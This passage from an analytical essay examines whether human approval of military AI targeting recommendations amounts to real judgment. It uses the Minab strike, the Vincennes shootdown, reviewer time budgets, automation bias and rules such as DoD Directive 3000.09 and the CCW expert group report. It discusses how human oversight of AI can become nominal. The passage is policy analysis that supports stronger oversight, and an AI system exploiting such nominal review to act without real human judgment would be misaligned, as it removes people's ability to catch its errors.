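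The hindsight problem in accident reports is severe here because everyone who reads about Minab knows which of more than 1,000 targets was a school. That makes the 2019 remark look like an obvious warning. A fairer test would be to take a random sample of targets from the same database and count how many had a similar remark. If half did, staff would have needed a better way to sort the remarks, but ignoring one would be much harder to excuse if only a handful did.

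Witnesses may also be sincere but wrong. The air controller supervisor on the Vincennes remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away. The tapes show that it passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit it. He seems to have remembered a real altitude but placed it before the hit instead of after. For Lavender and the Chinese ship, the public has witnesses' accounts but no tapes to compare them with.

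Most of what is known about Minab comes from unnamed officials, whom reporters have good reasons to protect. But readers cannot judge what these officials saw firsthand or whom they want to blame. An official who opposed the staff cuts may stress the missing civilian-harm review, and a company has an interest in stressing bad data. The Los Angeles Times carries Bloomberg's reporting on Minab, and The Straits Times and Zee News draw on it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports.

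Official reports can also be incomplete. Censors removed parts of Fogarty's report before its release. The warnings it reproduces describe the Vincennes as operating in international waters, but in 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters when it fired. These problems do not undermine the altitude data, which the crew of the Sides supported, but they are a reason to trust an inquiry more on some questions than on others.

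The Vincennes tapes recorded the data that Aegis held and many of the operators' actions, but investigators could not recover how the captain and his main air-defence adviser had used their displays. This gap in the record would be larger for an AI system, because the software may have changed by the time an inquiry begins. Investigators would need the software version in use, the data it received, its exact output, and a record of what each person opened and when.

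## When a human approval is a human judgment

If the air-defence cell shoots down the transport, the log will show that the commander approved the shot and when, but not whether the commander judged the aircraft to be hostile or simply accepted what the screen displayed. Official assurances tend not to address this difference. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV.

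Such assurances assume that because a person approves each action, that person has judged it. This is true only if the approver knows enough about the situation, has enough time, can check the recommendation against something independent of it, and is really free to refuse.

Critics, including the witnesses at the September 2026 congressional hearing that Oliverio reported on, doubt that these conditions usually hold. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for that hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covers decision support systems as well as autonomous weapons. According to Kahn and colleagues, the legal scholars Dorsey and Bo are among those who warn that officers could become passive recipients of a system's output.

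### What an approver has to know

The commander in the air-defence cell got all three SAGAT questions about track 7 wrong. The commander could still approve the shot with one keystroke, but that approval would not be an informed judgment.

But an approver needs to know only what the role requires, not everything the staff know. For the commander, that includes what else the aircraft could be, whether anyone has checked the alternatives, and how long the decision can wait.

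A high approval rate does not show whether reviewers are judging the recommendations. If software is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of its recommendations, and one who never reads them will approve 100%. Planting errors among the recommendations and counting how many each reviewer rejects would tell the two apart more easily.

### A time budget

Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 recommendations a day, roughly the number of targets that US forces hit on the first day of the 2026 war against Iran. If 20 reviewers each spend ten hours a day on reviews, they have 12,000 minutes in total, or 12 minutes for each recommendation.

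That is an average. If 400 recommendations arrive in two hours, the ten people on duty have three minutes for each.

The checks for a target on land might take this long:

| Check | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Open the original image or report and note its date | 3 |
| Compare it with the latest picture of the place | 7 |
| Look for civilian use in a separate source | 8 |
| Estimate the likely harm to civilians nearby | 10 |
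| Record the reasons for the decision | 2 |
| Total | 30 |

These times are invented, and a real headquarters would have to time its own staff. On these figures, 20 reviewers can fully check 400 recommendations a day. Checking all 1,000 would take 50 reviewers.

The headquarters could also save time by sorting the recommendations. If 800 are simple cases that need five minutes each, such as a tank that a drone is watching in open desert, and 200 need the full 30 minutes, the total is 10,000 minutes, which fits the budget. But at this volume, software would probably do the sorting, and if it wrongly classed a school as a simple case, the school would get five minutes of review instead of 30.

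Supporters of AI can fairly reply that it also frees time for judgment. Suppose staff without AI spend 40 minutes gathering information about a target and 20 minutes judging it. If software does the gathering almost instantly, the same staff could spend 60 minutes judging one target, 20 minutes on each of three, or two minutes on each of 30. Commanders choose among these options when they decide how many targets to strike. Some of the gathering would also have helped the staff understand the target, so 20 minutes of judgment may achieve less without it.

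### Something to check against, and freedom to refuse

Extra time helps a reviewer little if every source repeats the same mistake. A reviewer who compared the Minab recommendation with the outdated target database would probably have found that they matched. A recent satellite image would have been a better check. When AI also assembles the file that a reviewer reads, the reviewer needs access to material the software did not select.

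How free a person is to refuse depends on the consequences they would face for refusing. Keating suggests that people who want a human in the loop have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to report an apparent American missile launch to his superiors. Petrov was right, but he took a serious risk, and few organisations can count on having an officer like him on duty.

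Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. This should make it easier to refuse a strike, but a headquarters can easily reverse the effect. A tired reviewer has a reason to approve if approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation, or if superiors count how many recommendations each person clears.

The default when the reviewer does nothing also matters. NDTV reports that the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, as the doctrine describes it, a person initiates each action, so an unread recommendation leads to no strike. It can lead to one if the AI initiates the action and a person can only stop it. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but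 does not supply them.

An essay published by E-International Relations (2022) argues that a military decision is the output of a longer process, so AI can shape it well before anyone approves it. US Army and Marine Corps staffs, for example, plan "decision points" in advance and list suitable responses to particular events. This can strengthen human judgment, because people choose the responses while they have time to think. But during the battle someone still has to decide whether the listed event has happened. If AI makes that assessment and gets it wrong, the commander may approve a carefully considered response to an event that has not happened.

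### What the rules ask for

Three documents are particularly relevant, but only one clearly covers decision support.

| | Status | What it asks for | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, revised 2023 | Pentagon policy | Weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Only as a function of a weapon system |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Voluntary | Training that reduces automation bias | Yes |
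| UN expert group's report, 2026 | Basis for further talks | Control and human judgment over autonomous weapons | Only as part of such a weapon |

The directive covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. A classifier might therefore fall under it when built into a missile battery but probably not when run on a headquarters network. The word "appropriate" is also deliberately loose. A 2021 Congressional Research Service report, cited in the E-International Relations essay, noted that the directive leaves flexibility to suit the context and the weapon.

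The directive may soon change, if it has not already. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that it "absolutely needs updating". His examples were mine-hunting systems and a space-based missile interceptor, so he did not seem to be proposing that it cover decision support. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June directed national security agencies to speed up their use of AI. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg story, adds that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That deadline fell in early September, so readers relying on the 2023 wording may want to check that it is still in force.

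The Political Declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, applies to "personnel who use or approve the use of military AI capabilities". Kahn and colleagues quote its clause on automation bias, which says states should train these people to understand what a system can and cannot do. Such training covers part of what an approver has to know, but it does not give the approver more time. In Skitka's flight-simulator experiment, training reduced automation bias without removing it.

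The UN group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the group's chair says the report requires control and human judgment and specifies how people should exercise them. He had explained earlier, in another UN transcript, that the report's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. On that reading, the description covers a missile system that can select and attack targets by itself, even if its crew approves every shot, but not software that can only rank targets.

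States disagree about how much this requirement adds. Turkey said it sets no new legal standard. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the affirmation that legal compliance requires human control and judgment, but says Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text.

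A December 2025 draft of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) told states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Austria complained that a few delegations had important paragraphs deleted at the last minute, so the final wording may differ.

In November 2026 the treaty's members gave experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that they had not agreed to negotiate a binding one immediately. The ICRC had argued in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that meaningful human control requires realistic testing and predictable behaviour. The paper is about weapons, but its reasoning applies equally to software that advises a commander,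 because nobody can sensibly judge a recommendation without some idea of when the software goes wrong.

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. These duties apply however a commander chose the target, including with decision support, but they don't specify how much time a reviewer needs.

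### Better decisions without more judgment

Defenders of military AI say it improves what people know. National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use* gives an example from the war against Iran, when AI tools helped to lower the classification of secret intelligence quickly so that drone operators could see it sooner. An official at US Special Operations Command said AI is there to enhance operators' judgment, not replace it. The command's head, Admiral Frank Bradley, was more cautious and said operators must remain confident that force will go only where they intend.

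People also make serious mistakes without AI, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Training may help, since West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. Helen Toner of Georgetown University notes that commanders are also motivated to be careful because they want to avoid friendly fire and civilian deaths. But that motivation does not give them the time or information to notice a mistake.

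Most of these points support using AI, but they don't show that an approval is a judgment. Suppose software makes 10 wrong identifications in 1,000 and an unaided staff makes 50. A headquarters could reasonably prefer the software even if its reviewers never caught an error. But its safeguard would then be the software's accuracy, and it would need evidence other than a person's approval that the software stays accurate when an enemy is trying to fool it.

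### Who answers for an error that many people shared

The UN group's December 2025 draft stated that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". By that standard, the classifier cannot be responsible for the loss of the transport, but several people might be.

The commander approved the shot and has to answer for it. How much blame the commander deserves depends on what was possible in the three minutes available, and there was time to ask the liaison one question. The liaison is at fault for staying silent if the job included reporting overdue flights to the identification officer. If no procedure required this, whoever wrote the procedures bears more of the responsibility. The developers should have told the cell that they had trained the classifier on very few aircraft with broken transponders.

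Blaming one of these people does not necessarily reduce the blame on the others. If the developers failed to warn the cell, the commander is still just as much at fault for not asking, unless a warning would have prompted the commander to ask.

Kahn and colleagues, citing Dorsey and Bo, write that over-reliance is better described as human error than as a software fault, unless an organisation's procedures tell operators to follow recommendations without thinking critically. That exception should also cover organisations that have no such procedure but leave operators too little time to think critically. A headquarters that allows three minutes for a 30-minute check has much the same effect on its reviewers as one that orders them not to think.

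Suppose 20 of the 1,000 daily recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors when they complete every check but 30% when they have to hurry. Hurrying then raises the number of wrong strikes from 4 a day to 14. Each of the 20 reviewers approves fewer than one wrong strike a day on average, so each error may look like an individual lapse. Investigators who examined the errors one at a time could blame 14 reviewers without asking who decided that 20 reviewers were enough. The officer who decided this also made a judgment about the strikes, and could reasonably have to sign for the number of minutes it allowed for each review.
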